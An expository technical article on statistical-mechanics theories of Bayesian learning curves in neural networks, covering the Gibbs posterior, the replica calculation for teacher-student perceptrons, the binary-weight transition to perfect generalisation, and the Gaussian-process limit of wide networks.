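# Statistical-mechanics theories of Bayesian learning curves in neural networks

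## What is a Bayesian learning curve?

A learning curve is a graph of a model's error on new data against the number of examples in its training set. Statistical-mechanics theories predict these curves for neural networks using methods that physicists developed for materials made of very many interacting particles. The theories apply most directly to Bayesian networks, where learning produces a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Early work, much of it from the 1990s, dealt with very small networks. Current theories cover networks with several hidden layers, including some that take real images as input.

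*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) formally defines a learning curve as a learner's expected error on a fresh example from the same source as its training data, averaged over many random training sets of P examples, as a function of P. Without the averaging, the result is an individual curve, which depends on the particular training sets. Averaging over many different problems too gives a problem-average curve, which suits Bayesian methods because they start from a distribution over possible problems. Many neural-network papers also use the term for error against training time, and *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) uses it for error against the number of hidden layers as well.

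### Prior, posterior and free energy

Take a network with d input numbers, one hidden layer of N units and a single output:

f(x; θ) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ( (1/√d) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ )

Here θ stands for all the weights, a and W, and the activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh. A deeper network has more layers of the same kind between W and a. L is the number of hidden layers, and N is the width of each.

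Before any data arrive, a Bayesian learner assigns a probability p(θ) to every setting of the weights. This is the prior. The usual choice makes each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ, which imitates the random starting point of ordinary training. The data are P inputs x₁, …, x_P with labels y₁, …, y_P, and the loss adds up the squared misfits:

E(θ) = ½ Σ_μ ( y_μ − f(x_μ; θ) )²

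The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels on the supposition that θ is correct. If each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance T, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−E(θ)/T). Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior and normalises, and the result is the posterior:

p(θ | data) = p(θ) exp(−E(θ)/T) / Z, with Z = ∫ p(θ) exp(−E(θ)/T) dθ

This is a Gibbs distribution, which describes a system in contact with a heat bath. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) treats the loss as the energy and the weights as the microscopic degrees of freedom. T is the temperature and Z the partition function. At very high T, the data hardly matter and the posterior reverts to the prior. As T goes to zero, the posterior concentrates on the weight settings with the smallest training loss, which is why *Generalization of Gibbs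 and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) studies low temperatures. A network with many more weights than examples usually has a continuum of such settings, and the prior then determines how much each one counts.

The temperature T can represent noise in the training process instead of noise in the labels. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, got the same distribution by assuming that training is random. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in their *Lecture notes*, make the link precise for Langevin training, a form of gradient descent with added random noise that has the posterior as its long-run distribution. Baglioni and colleagues give a more practical reason for starting from the posterior, which is that the theorist doesn't have to choose a training algorithm or its settings.

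The free energy is F = −T ln Z. Taking the logarithm of the posterior and averaging shows that F equals the average loss under the posterior plus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far the data have moved the posterior from the prior. A good fit lowers the first term, while the second grows as the posterior moves away from the prior to achieve that fit.

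Errors come out as derivatives. Write β for 1/T and angle brackets for an average over the posterior. Differentiating ln Z with respect to β brings down a factor −E, so the average squared training error per example is

ε_train = (2/P) ⟨E⟩ = −(2/P) ∂ ln Z / ∂β

For the test error, add a term −h (y₀ − f(x₀; θ))² to the exponent inside Z, where (x₀, y₀) is a new example and h a dummy variable. Then

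ε_test = ⟨ (y₀ − f(x₀; θ))² ⟩ = −∂ ln Z / ∂h at h = 0

*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) uses this method, with h as an external magnetic field. The differentiation is easy, but Z is hard to compute because it is an integral over every weight in the network. Most of the theory consists of ways to compute it when the network is large.

### One draw from the posterior, or the average of all of them

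The test error above belongs to a single network drawn at random from the posterior, and many papers name it the Gibbs error. A Bayesian can do something else with the posterior, which is to average the outputs of all the networks in it and predict with the mean ⟨f(x₀)⟩. The two errors differ by a definite amount:

⟨ (y₀ − f(x₀))² ⟩ = ( y₀ − ⟨f(x₀)⟩ )² + ⟨ (f(x₀) − ⟨f(x₀)⟩)² ⟩

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance, the scatter of the individual networks around that mean. Statisticians often use these terms for averages over training sets, but here the training set is fixed and only the weights vary. Published curves use different definitions of the error. Baglioni and colleagues compute the error of a single draw, while many papers on optimal learning compute the error of the mean. Some authors, including Helias and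 colleagues, also include an overall factor of ½.

For squared error, the variance only adds to the error, so the mean prediction never does worse than the average draw. The gap between them is known exactly in one important case, the teacher-student setting. A target network, the teacher, produces the labels, and a second network, the student, has to infer the teacher's function from the examples. The student is Bayes-optimal if its prior is the distribution that the teacher's weights came from, its likelihood has the true noise level, and it predicts with the posterior mean. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) studies a student that has the right activation, prior and noise variance and lacks only the teacher's weights. No method that uses the same data has a lower average squared error, so this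 student's learning curve is a lower bound on the error of every training algorithm.

For such a student, the error of a draw is exactly twice the error of the mean when both are measured against the teacher's noise-free output. This follows from a symmetry called the Nishimori identity, which *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (2019) proves in two lines. Picking the teacher first and then generating labels gives the same joint distribution as picking the labels first and then drawing the teacher from the posterior, so on average the teacher is interchangeable with a posterior draw. Two independent draws differ by twice the variance in mean square, so a draw and the teacher must too. That difference is also the variance plus the squared bias, which is the error of the mean. The average squared bias therefore equals the average variance, and the draw's error is twice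 the mean's. *The committee machine* (2018) derives the relation for a small two-layer network. If the test labels are noisy, the noise variance must first be subtracted from both errors, as in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025).

### A network with one weight

The smallest example has a single weight w and output wx. The prior on w is Gaussian with variance 1, and each input is +1 or −1. The labels are y = w₀x plus noise of variance 0.25, where the teacher's weight w₀ is drawn from the same prior. The Bayes-optimal temperature is then T = 0.25.

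Each example adds x²/T = 4 to the precision (the inverse variance) of the posterior, which starts at 1. After P examples the posterior is Gaussian with

mean m = 4 Σ_μ x_μ y_μ / (1 + 4P), variance v = 1/(1 + 4P)

By the argument above, the average error of the mean prediction equals v. It is 1 with no data, 0.2 at P = 1 and 1/17, or about 0.059, at P = 4. The average error of a single draw is 0.4 at P = 1 and about 0.118 at P = 4. At large P, both curves fall like 1/P.

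Against noisy test labels, a draw has error 0.65 at P = 1 and 0.37 at P = 4, and the error falls toward 0.25 as P grows. Its average training error is 0.25 at every P, so training error alone would not show that the student is learning. By the same symmetry, a draw from any Bayes-optimal student fits the training labels, on average, exactly as well as the teacher does, and the teacher's only error is the label noise.

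At T = 0 and P = 1, the learner fits its one label exactly. This raises the error of the mean prediction from 0.2 to 0.25, but lowers the error of a single draw from 0.4 to 0.25 because the draws no longer scatter. The best temperature for the average of many networks is therefore too high for a single network. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* reports that in richer models, the error need not rise steadily with temperature when no setting of the student's weights reproduces the target.

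### Random data, fixed data and worst cases

The value 0.2 is an average over teachers, inputs and noise. For a fixed teacher w₀, the error of the mean prediction, averaged over inputs and noise, is (w₀² + 4P)/(1 + 4P)². At P = 1 this is 0.16 for a teacher with weight 0 and 0.52 for a teacher with weight 3, and it grows without limit as w₀ does. The error also depends on the dataset. If w₀ = 1 and the one example has x = 1, noise of +0.5 gives a label of 1.5, a mean prediction of 1.2 and a squared error of 0.04, while noise of −0.5 gives a squared error of 0.36. The posterior variance is 0.2 in both cases, and we can't tell from the posterior which dataset gave the smaller error.

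Anyone building a theory of large networks has to choose between these levels. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) average ln Z over random teachers and random data. The logarithm inside the average makes the calculation hard, and they use the replica method to get around it. The resulting formula depends only on the distribution of the data, not on a particular dataset. Baglioni and colleagues instead compute the error for one given training set, which enters the calculation through the similarities between its inputs. Their approach can therefore make predictions for a particular collection of photographs, even though nobody can write down the distribution the photographs come from.

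In a large system, the two kinds of curve should agree if the data follow the assumed distribution. Physicists expect the free energy per example to be self-averaging, meaning it barely varies from one random dataset to another. This has been proved for some models but is assumed in the Sobolev-training calculation.

The classical worst-case bounds of Vapnik and Chervonenkis (VC) limit the error of any function that fits the training data, for every input distribution and every target. When the target belongs to the learner's class of functions, the bound is roughly d/P, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of the size of the class, and P is the number of training examples. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, explains where this falls short. The bound is vacuous while P is smaller than d, which for a network is roughly its number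 of weights, yet experiments on handwritten digits had found good generalisation with far fewer examples than that. Physicists had also computed curves with phase transitions, which are sudden drops in error at some value of P. A smooth upper bound is consistent with such drops but doesn't predict them.

*Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) compares a more modern worst-case bound with the actual error of a posterior draw in the teacher-student setting, and finds them far apart. The typical-case curve is more informative when its assumptions hold, but it comes with no guarantee when they fail, and Gaussian teacher weights and Gaussian inputs are strong assumptions. Haussler and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both approaches by deriving rigorous bounds that show phase transitions, but these bounds require knowing the input distribution and cover only finite classes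 of functions.

Viering and Loog collect many learning curves that go up, where more data makes the learner worse. The curve of a Bayes-optimal student, averaged over problems, cannot go up, because on average the student does at least as well as any other method, including one that discards an example.

### How many examples for how wide a network

Exact results for a network of given size are rare, so theorists let the width N go to infinity and choose how fast the number of training examples P grows with it. This choice largely determines what the theory can describe. A network with one hidden layer and d inputs has about Nd weights. If N and d are both 1,000, that is about a million weights, and a million examples provide much more information about them than 1,000 do.

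| Limit | Examples per weight | What a theory can predict |
|---|---|---|
| P fixed, N → ∞ | goes to zero | The distribution of outputs for any given dataset, from a Gaussian process whose measure of similarity between inputs is fixed in advance |
| P proportional to N, with d growing like N | goes to zero like 1/N | The change in error due to finite width, through a few numbers that rescale or reweight that similarity measure |
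| P proportional to N², with d growing like N | stays constant | The Bayes-optimal error for a teacher network, and the P at which hidden units of the student align with the teacher's |

In the first limit, if the output has its standard scaling, the individual weights keep the statistics they had under the prior. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) finds that in the second limit, the proportional regime, the hidden weights become correlated and shift by a finite amount. How much this helps depends on the task. It helps very little when the teacher network has random weights and the inputs are unstructured and Gaussian. Nguyen and Barbier note that when P grows only as fast as d, optimal learning in this setting reduces to linear regression, a reduction studied in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025).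 There are too few examples to locate any single hidden unit of the teacher. The reduction does not settle what happens with real images, which have more structure.

An actual network has fixed values of P and N, so none of these limits applies to it exactly. Baglioni and colleagues sample networks of width 200 with up to about a thousand training examples. The load P/N is then at most around 5, and the proportional regime is the natural description. Barbier and colleagues sample a network with d = 150 and N = 75, which has 11,325 weights, and plot its error against P/d². At P/d² = 1 there are 22,500 training examples and the load is 300, so a theory that assumes P is proportional to N would be of little use.

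## How does the replica method compute a learning curve?

The replica method is easiest to follow on the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. A perceptron with weights w sorts each input x into one of two classes by the sign of the weighted sum w·x. A teacher perceptron with weights w₀ supplies the labels, y = sign(w₀·x), and a student perceptron has to infer w₀ from P labeled examples. Each input is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. P and d go to infinity together at a fixed ratio α = P/d, the number of examples per weight.

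Multiplying w by a positive constant changes no output, so nothing is lost by giving both weight vectors length √d. The student's error then depends on a single order parameter, the overlap R = w·w₀/d, which is the cosine of the angle between student and teacher. The two disagree about an input only if it lies between the plane where the student changes its answer and the plane where the teacher does. That wedge takes up a fraction angle/π of all directions, so the probability of a wrong label is

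ε = arccos(R)/π

A student at right angles to the teacher has R = 0 and does no better than chance. If the teacher adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to its sum before taking the sign, the error becomes arccos(R/√(1+σ²))/π (*Non-equilibrium physics*, 2023). With σ = 0.1, even a perfect student (R = 1) gets about 3% of labels wrong.

The loss here counts misclassified training examples instead of summing squared errors. For a noise-free teacher, the right temperature is T = 0, where the posterior is uniform over all students that classify every training example correctly. Z is the fraction of students that do so, and drawing one of them at random is known in the older literature as Gibbs learning.

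### Averaging Z or averaging its logarithm

The errors are derivatives of ln Z, so we have to average ln Z over random datasets. Physicists call this the quenched average, after disordered materials whose impurities are frozen in place. The annealed average, which averages Z first and then takes the logarithm, is much easier to compute. The two can differ a lot, because Z is exponentially small in d and a few rare datasets can dominate its mean.

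Suppose that Z is e^(−2d) for nearly every dataset, but e^(−d) for a fraction e^(−d/2) of datasets. The average of ln Z is then −2d, up to a negligible correction. The average of Z is about e^(−1.5d), so the annealed calculation gives −1.5d. At d = 100, the rare datasets occur about twice in 10²² draws, so they will never be encountered in practice, yet they determine the annealed value. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithm, so any error in the annealed calculation is an overestimate of the average of ln Z.

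For the perceptron, the annealed calculation takes a few lines. A student with error ε fits P independent examples with probability (1−ε)^P. The fraction of students at angle πε from the teacher is proportional to sin(πε)^d when d is large. The average of Z is therefore an integral over ε of

exp{ d [ ln sin(πε) + α ln(1−ε) ] }

For large d only the maximum of the bracket matters, and setting its derivative to zero gives π cot(πε) = α/(1−ε). With many examples per weight, this becomes ε ≈ d/P. The power of P is right, but the constant is about 60% too large. This is because averaging Z weights each dataset by its own Z, so the datasets that many students fit, which are the least informative, count the most.

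### From many students to one equation

The replica method starts from the identity

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (n→0) (1/n) ln ⟨Zⁿ⟩

where the angle brackets now mean an average over datasets. At n = 1 the right-hand side is the annealed average. For a whole number n, Zⁿ is an integral over n students w₁, …, w_n, the replicas. They don't influence each other directly, but, as *Generalisation and the Risk–Entropy Curve* (2022) points out, all of them see the same training examples. Averaging over those examples therefore ties the replicas together.

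Each example x gives n+1 sums u_a = w_a·x/√d, where a = 0 is the teacher. Since x is Gaussian, the sums are jointly Gaussian with variance 1, and the covariance of u_a and u_b is the overlap Q_ab = w_a·w_b/d. The replicas all fit the example if all n+1 sums have the same sign, which happens with probability G(Q). The P examples are independent, so together they contribute a factor G(Q)^P, which depends on the weights only through the overlaps.

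The integral over weights can now become an integral over overlaps, provided it includes the volume of weight settings that have a given Q. For large d this volume grows like (det Q)^(d/2), and so

⟨Zⁿ⟩ ≈ ∫ dQ exp{ d [ ½ ln det Q + α ln G(Q) ] }

The integral over nd weights is now an integral over n(n+1)/2 overlaps, with a large factor d in the exponent. The saddle-point method replaces this integral with the value of the integrand where the exponent is stationary.

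Finding that point among all possible matrices Q would be hard, and then letting n go to zero would be harder. Calculations therefore usually assume replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of students has the same overlap q and every student has the same overlap R with the teacher. In the matched case, where the student has the teacher's prior and the correct noise level, q equals R because, by the Nishimori identity, the teacher is interchangeable with a student drawn from the posterior. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* finds this equality in a noisy perceptron when the student's noise level equals the teacher's. At other student noise levels, q and R differ and the calculation needs both.

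With every off-diagonal entry equal to R, the determinant is (1−R)ⁿ(1+nR). To find G, split each sum into a shared part and a private part, u_a = √R t + √(1−R) z_a, where t and all the z_a are independent standard Gaussians. For given t the signs are independent. If H(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds u, Dt stands for (1/√(2π)) e^(−t²/2) dt and γ = √(R/(1−R)), then

G = 2 ∫ Dt H(γt)^(n+1)

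Nothing in these two formulas requires n to be a whole number any longer. Expanding them to first order in n and dividing by n gives the average of ln Z per weight:

f(R) = ½ [ R + ln(1−R) ] + 2α ∫ Dt H(γt) ln H(γt)

The first term measures how small a fraction of all students has overlap R. The second is minus the information in the labels. At overlap R, the student population assigns a label probability H(γt) or 1 − H(γt), and −2∫ Dt H ln H is the average information gained from seeing the label. This average is ln 2, or one bit per label, at R = 0 and shrinks as the labels become predictable.

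Setting the derivative of f to zero and integrating once by parts yields the equation for the overlap:

R = (α/π) √(1−R) ∫ Dt exp(−Rt²/2) / H(√R t)

For networks with hidden units, the steps are the same, but a matrix of overlaps between student and teacher units replaces R, as in the multi-layer calculation of Barbier, Camilli and colleagues. The method also works for regression with a fixed kernel.

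### The curves for continuous weights

When the examples are few, the equation reduces to R ≈ 2α/π, the small-sample law that *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) recovers as the classical limit of a quantum model. With many examples, R approaches 1 and the integral approaches 2.264. Then √(1−R) ≈ π/(2.264α), and since arccos R ≈ √(2(1−R)) near R = 1, the error of a posterior draw is

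ε ≈ √2/(2.264 α) ≈ 0.625 d/P

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives a new input the label that most of the posterior favours. For a perceptron this is the label that the average weight vector produces, as Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, note. The average vector is shorter than the vectors it averages. Its squared length is qd, which equals Rd, and its inner product with the teacher is also Rd. The cosine of its angle to the teacher is therefore R/√R = √R, and

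ε_Bayes = arccos(√R)/π ≈ 0.442 d/P at large P

This is lower than the error of a single draw by a factor of √2. A draw has twice the squared error of the mean, but classification error is proportional to an angle, which scales as the square root of the squared error.

Solving the equation at a few values of R gives the following curve, with the annealed result beside it.

| P/d | Overlap R | Error of a posterior draw | Bayes-optimal error | Annealed estimate |
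|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| 3.99 | 0.90 | 0.144 | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| 9.64 | 0.98 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.092 |
| large | near 1 | 0.625 d/P | 0.442 d/P | 1.00 d/P |

The annealed estimate is good when there are few examples per weight. Its first-order law is also R ≈ 2α/π, and at one example per weight the estimate is still only 5% too high. The large-P laws become accurate slowly as P grows. At P/d = 3.99, the first of them predicts 0.157 for a posterior draw, while the true value is 0.144.

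Averaging helps most when data are scarce. At one example per hundred weights, a single posterior draw has error 0.498, barely better than chance, while the Bayes classifier has error 0.475. The single draw's error depends on R, which is about 0.0064 here, whereas the Bayes classifier's error depends on the square root of R, which is 0.08.

*Generalisation and the Risk–Entropy Curve* credits Elizabeth Gardner's 1988 work with the first calculation of the large-sample behaviour. That year, Gardner used the replica method to calculate the volume of weights that fit random labels, and showed that a perceptron can fit up to 2d of them. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues trace the version with a teacher to a later paper by Gardner and Bernard Derrida. Opper and Haussler published the Bayes-optimal curve in 1991.

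### Binary weights and the jump to zero error

When every weight of the teacher and student is restricted to +1 or −1, there are 2^d possible students instead of a continuum, and the learning curve has a different shape. Györgyi, and separately Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, found in 1990 that the error falls gradually at first and then drops to exactly zero at a finite value of P/d. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) dates the study of phase transitions in supervised learning to Györgyi's paper.

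A physicist would explain the jump as a contest between entropy and energy. The entropy is the logarithm of the number of students at a given distance from the teacher, and the energy is the penalty for misclassifying examples. Haussler and colleagues set the contest out in its annealed form, for inputs from any distribution that looks the same in all directions. A student that differs from the teacher in k of its d weights has overlap 1 − 2k/d, which means k/d = sin²(πε/2). The expected number of students with error ε that survive all P examples is then roughly

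exp{ d [ S(sin²(πε/2)) + α ln(1−ε) ] }, with S(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p)

Near the teacher, the entropy term shrinks almost like ε² and the energy term only like ε, so the energy term dominates at small ε, however few examples per weight there are. With continuous weights, the entropy term is ln sin(πε), which rises so steeply from minus infinity as ε increases from zero that the most numerous survivors always have some nonzero error. More examples move that error closer to zero, and the learning curve falls smoothly.

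Suppose d is 10,000, P is 12,500, and a student differs from the teacher only in the sign of one weight. This student has overlap 0.9998 with the teacher and error 0.0064, so it misclassifies about 80 of the training examples on average. The chance that it fits them all is around e^(−80), and there are only 10,000 such students, so almost certainly none of them does. The same is true of the teacher's other close neighbours. As P grows, the last students to be eliminated have errors near 0.25, where there are enough students for some to fit every example by chance. Once these are eliminated, only the teacher remains.

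Haussler and colleagues find that the bracket is negative at every nonzero ε once α exceeds 1.448. Beyond that point the expected number of wrong students that fit the data tends to zero, and so does the probability that even one exists. This proof applies to any algorithm that fits all the examples. Bounds that use only the total number of students guarantee zero error only after about d^(3/2) examples, which for d = 10,000 is on the order of a million instead of 14,480. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* had given the first rigorous result, a guarantee at α = 2.082 for inputs of +1s and −1s.

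The actual jump comes earlier. The replica calculation for binary weights keeps the information term of f(R) and replaces ½[R + ln(1−R)] by a count of binary students. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, derive the general formula, and in the matched case at zero temperature it reduces to

f(R) = min over r of { −r(1+R)/2 + ∫ Dz ln[2 cosh(√r z + r)] } + 2α ∫ Dt H(γt) ln H(γt)

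Here r is an auxiliary variable fixed by R = ∫ Dz tanh(√r z + r), and f is the logarithm of the number of surviving students, divided by d. The value of f at its interior maximum falls steadily as α grows and reaches zero at α = 1.245. A negative f would mean fewer than one surviving student, so from this point on the solution is R = 1 with f = 0, where only the teacher survives. Just before R jumps to 1, it is about 0.69, which gives an error of 0.26 for a posterior draw and 0.19 for the Bayes classifier. Both errors drop to zero at the jump.

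Published values of the threshold differ slightly. Haussler and colleagues give 1.245, as does *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), and solving the equations above gives the same value. Malatesta and colleagues give 1.249, as do Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues. Haussler and colleagues also report that computer enumerations of every student, for d up to 32, were consistent with the replica curve.

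Between 1.245 and 1.448, the annealed and quenched averages disagree. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, show that the expected number of wrong students that fit the data grows exponentially with d up to 1.44797. Yet a typical dataset in this range leaves none. The expectation is large only because a few datasets leave an enormous number of them.

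A binary teacher contains d bits, and a label can supply at most one, so perfect learning needs at least d examples. The perceptron needs 1.245d because its labels become partly predictable as the student improves, supplying an average of 0.80 bits each before the jump to perfect learning. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues study a teacher whose label depends only on whether the absolute value of its weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. When the cutoff makes both labels equally common, the student gains no overlap with the teacher before the transition. Each label therefore supplies a full bit, and the error falls from chance level to zero at P/d = 1.

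A jump can also occur with continuous weights. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* finds one when the label oscillates as the weighted sum grows. For a student with hardly any overlap with the teacher, each such label is almost a fair coin toss, so it contains nearly a full bit but exponentially little information about which direction to move the weights. Restricting the prior does not always cause a jump. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues find a smooth curve for the ordinary perceptron when some weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian.

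### Why algorithms stay trapped beyond the jump

Above α = 1.245 the data determine a binary teacher completely, but the teacher can still be hard to find, because f(R) has a second local maximum away from R = 1 that persists for some distance past the transition. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) describes the state of perfect generalisation as coexisting with a metastable spin-glass state, a disordered state in which a system can linger although a better one exists. Supercooled water similarly stays liquid below its freezing point until something triggers the formation of ice.

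Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues make this precise for one algorithm, generalised approximate message passing, which keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each weight and improves them in rounds. In the limit of large d, a simple recursion tracks the estimate's overlap R with the teacher, and the fixed points of the recursion are the stationary points of f. With no initial information about the teacher, the algorithm starts at R = 0 and stops at the first maximum of f it reaches. Up to α = 1.245 this is the highest maximum, and message passing is optimal. Between α = 1.245 and α = 1.493 the algorithm stops at a lower maximum, short of R = 1. At α = 1.493 the lower maximum disappears, and the algorithm reaches R = 1.

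They know of no efficient algorithm that does better in the gap and tend to conjecture that none exists. Earlier replica work had already found that the inferior maximum ends at 1.493, but had not given that value any algorithmic meaning. For the smooth perceptron with zero and Gaussian weights, message passing is optimal at every P/d, and ordinary logistic regression comes close to it.

Sampling from the posterior by small random changes is hard even before the jump. Flipping one weight of any student changes its answer on roughly 1/√d of all inputs, so a student that fits all the data almost certainly stops fitting dozens of examples after one flip. The typical solutions are isolated points. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists at least four algorithms that still find solutions when α is outside a window of about 1.0 to 1.5, and concludes that they can't be sampling the posterior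 evenly.

Malatesta and colleagues study the solutions that such algorithms find, which are rare but sit close together in wide regions. They add copies of the student, keep them at a fixed small distance from each other, and compute how many such groups exist. Up to α of about 1.154, wide regions of perfect fits exist and local algorithms reach them. Above that value, the wide region continues only at nonzero training error. A version of message passing run at positive temperature still reaches it at α well above 1.245, and the students it finds there generalise better than typical posterior draws but worse than the teacher.

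In the same calculation, the isolated solutions dominate the posterior at every finite temperature if the loss counts errors, because that loss jumps as soon as an example crosses the student's dividing plane. The freezing disappears at positive temperature if the loss instead grows continuously from zero with the size of the violation, and faster than its square root. A learning curve derived from the posterior is therefore a poor guide to how a local algorithm performs on this problem, and how poor depends on the loss.

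### What is proved, and where replica symmetry fails

Besides assuming replica symmetry, the derivation above has two weak steps. It computes ⟨Zⁿ⟩ for whole numbers n and then treats n as continuous, although the values at whole numbers do not in general determine a unique function. It also lets d go to infinity before n goes to zero, although the definition of ⟨ln Z⟩ requires the opposite order. Haussler and colleagues avoided replicas for this reason, writing in the 1990s that nobody had rigorously justified exchanging the limits.

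Later proofs of the replica formula use other methods and do not make the replica calculation itself rigorous. Reeves and Pfister (2019), in *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*, describe their proof that the formula is exact for the standard linear model, in which the labels are noisy weighted sums of the inputs. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved it for generalised linear models, where the label can be almost any function of the weighted sum, with or without noise. The perceptron is the special case in which this function is the sign. The theorem for generalised linear models covers the free energy, the overlap and the Bayes-optimal error. It also shows that ln Z per weight converges to the same value for almost every dataset, which proves self-averaging for these models.

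A method called adaptive interpolation connects the real problem by a continuous path to d separate problems, each with a single unknown weight and a noisy measurement of it, for which ln Z is easy to compute. Along the path, the change in ln Z equals the replica expression plus a remainder that depends on how much the overlap fluctuates. Because of the Nishimori identity, the overlap settles on one value, so the remainder vanishes.

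The theorem assumes independent random inputs, independent weights and a matched student. It establishes the formula, but the thresholds come from evaluating that formula numerically, without formal bounds on the error. The curves for continuous weights, the jump for binary weights and the success of message passing outside the gap are all well supported. Message passing has been proved to fail inside the gap, but the proof doesn't cover other algorithms.

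Replica symmetry is the assumption that two draws from the same posterior always have the same overlap. This holds in the matched case, even for binary weights below the jump, where the posterior consists of isolated points. There are exponentially many of these points, so two draws almost never pick the same one, and the overlap between different points is always R.

The replica-symmetric calculation fails for binary students with random labels. It gives a capacity of 4/π, or 1.27 labels per weight, but the capacity cannot exceed 1. There are 2^d students, and each fits P random labels with probability 2^(−P), so for P greater than d almost no dataset has a solution. One-step symmetry breaking corrects this by letting the overlaps take two values, a larger one for pairs of students drawn from the same cluster and a smaller one for pairs drawn from different clusters. It gives a capacity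 of about 0.83.

Malatesta and colleagues get a similar contradiction in the calculation that gives 1.154. A group of five nearby solutions contains a group of four, so the number of examples at which such groups vanish can't increase with the size of the group. In their replica-symmetric results it does increase for large groups, so they treat the threshold as an upper bound.

Replica symmetry can also break when the student cannot reproduce the teacher. *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feedforward Neural Networks* studies a binary student that receives only some of the teacher's inputs, and finds that the replica-symmetric curve needs a one-step symmetry-breaking correction. Seung and colleagues found that for such unrealizable targets the annealed approximation generally gets even the shape of the learning curve wrong, and that the posterior can split into many valleys separated by high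 barriers. None of the theorems above covers this case, although networks trained on real data usually fall under it.

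## Why does a very wide Bayesian network behave as a Gaussian process?

The replica method averages over random inputs, and each hidden unit adds more order parameters. A different simplification is to let the width N go to infinity while the training set stays fixed. This works for any inputs, including photographs. In this limit, the prior over weights induces a Gaussian process over functions, and the posterior can be computed with linear algebra.

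A Gaussian process is a random function f whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If its mean is zero, its covariance K(x, x′) = ⟨f(x) f(x′)⟩, called the kernel, determines it completely. If the values of f at two inputs are highly correlated, they tend to be similar, so a label for one input is informative about the other.

### One hidden layer

Take the network from the first section, and write g for the prior variance 1/λ of each weight:

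f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(hᵢ(x)), with hᵢ(x) = (1/√d) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

For a given input, hᵢ(x) is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, and its covariance between inputs x and x′ is g x·x′/d. The activation σ destroys this Gaussianity. But f is a sum of N independent, identically distributed terms, one for each hidden unit, and 1/√N is the factor that the central limit theorem requires. As N grows, the outputs at any finite set of inputs therefore approach a joint Gaussian. Their mean is zero because the aᵢ have mean zero, and their covariance is

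K(x, x′) = g ⟨σ(u) σ(u′)⟩

where u and u′ are Gaussian with the covariances of hᵢ(x) and hᵢ(x′). This is the NNGP kernel (short for neural network Gaussian process) of a network with one hidden layer. Radford Neal derived the limit in the mid-1990s.

At finite N, the output at x is still Gaussian for fixed hidden weights, with variance (g/N) Σᵢ σ(hᵢ(x))². This variance differs between draws of the hidden weights. For the ReLU activation, σ(u) = max(u, 0), its relative standard deviation is √(5/N), which is 22% at N = 100 and 2.2% at N = 10,000. A narrow network's output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, with heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

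### More hidden layers

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, repeat the argument layer by layer. Many networks also add a random constant, a bias, to each unit's sum, and b stands for its prior variance. The recursion is

K₀(x, x′) = b + g x·x′/d

K_l(x, x′) = b + g ⟨σ(u) σ(u′)⟩, with (u, u′) Gaussian with covariance K_{l−1}

and the output of a network with L hidden layers has kernel K_L. Each step needs only three numbers from the layer before, namely the variances q = K_{l−1}(x, x) and q′ = K_{l−1}(x′, x′) and the covariance k = K_{l−1}(x, x′). For some activations the average has a closed form. With θ = arccos(k/√(qq′)), the ReLU kernel is

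K_l(x, x′) = b + (g/2π) √(qq′) [ sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ]

and the kernel for the error function, σ = erf, is

K_l(x, x′) = b + (2g/π) arcsin( 2k / √((1 + 2q)(1 + 2q′)) )

Christopher Williams derived the kernel for one hidden layer of erf units in 1997. The ReLU formula comes from a 2009 paper by Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul, who were designing kernels to imitate deep networks. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that Cho and Saul reached the right recursion by a faulty argument.

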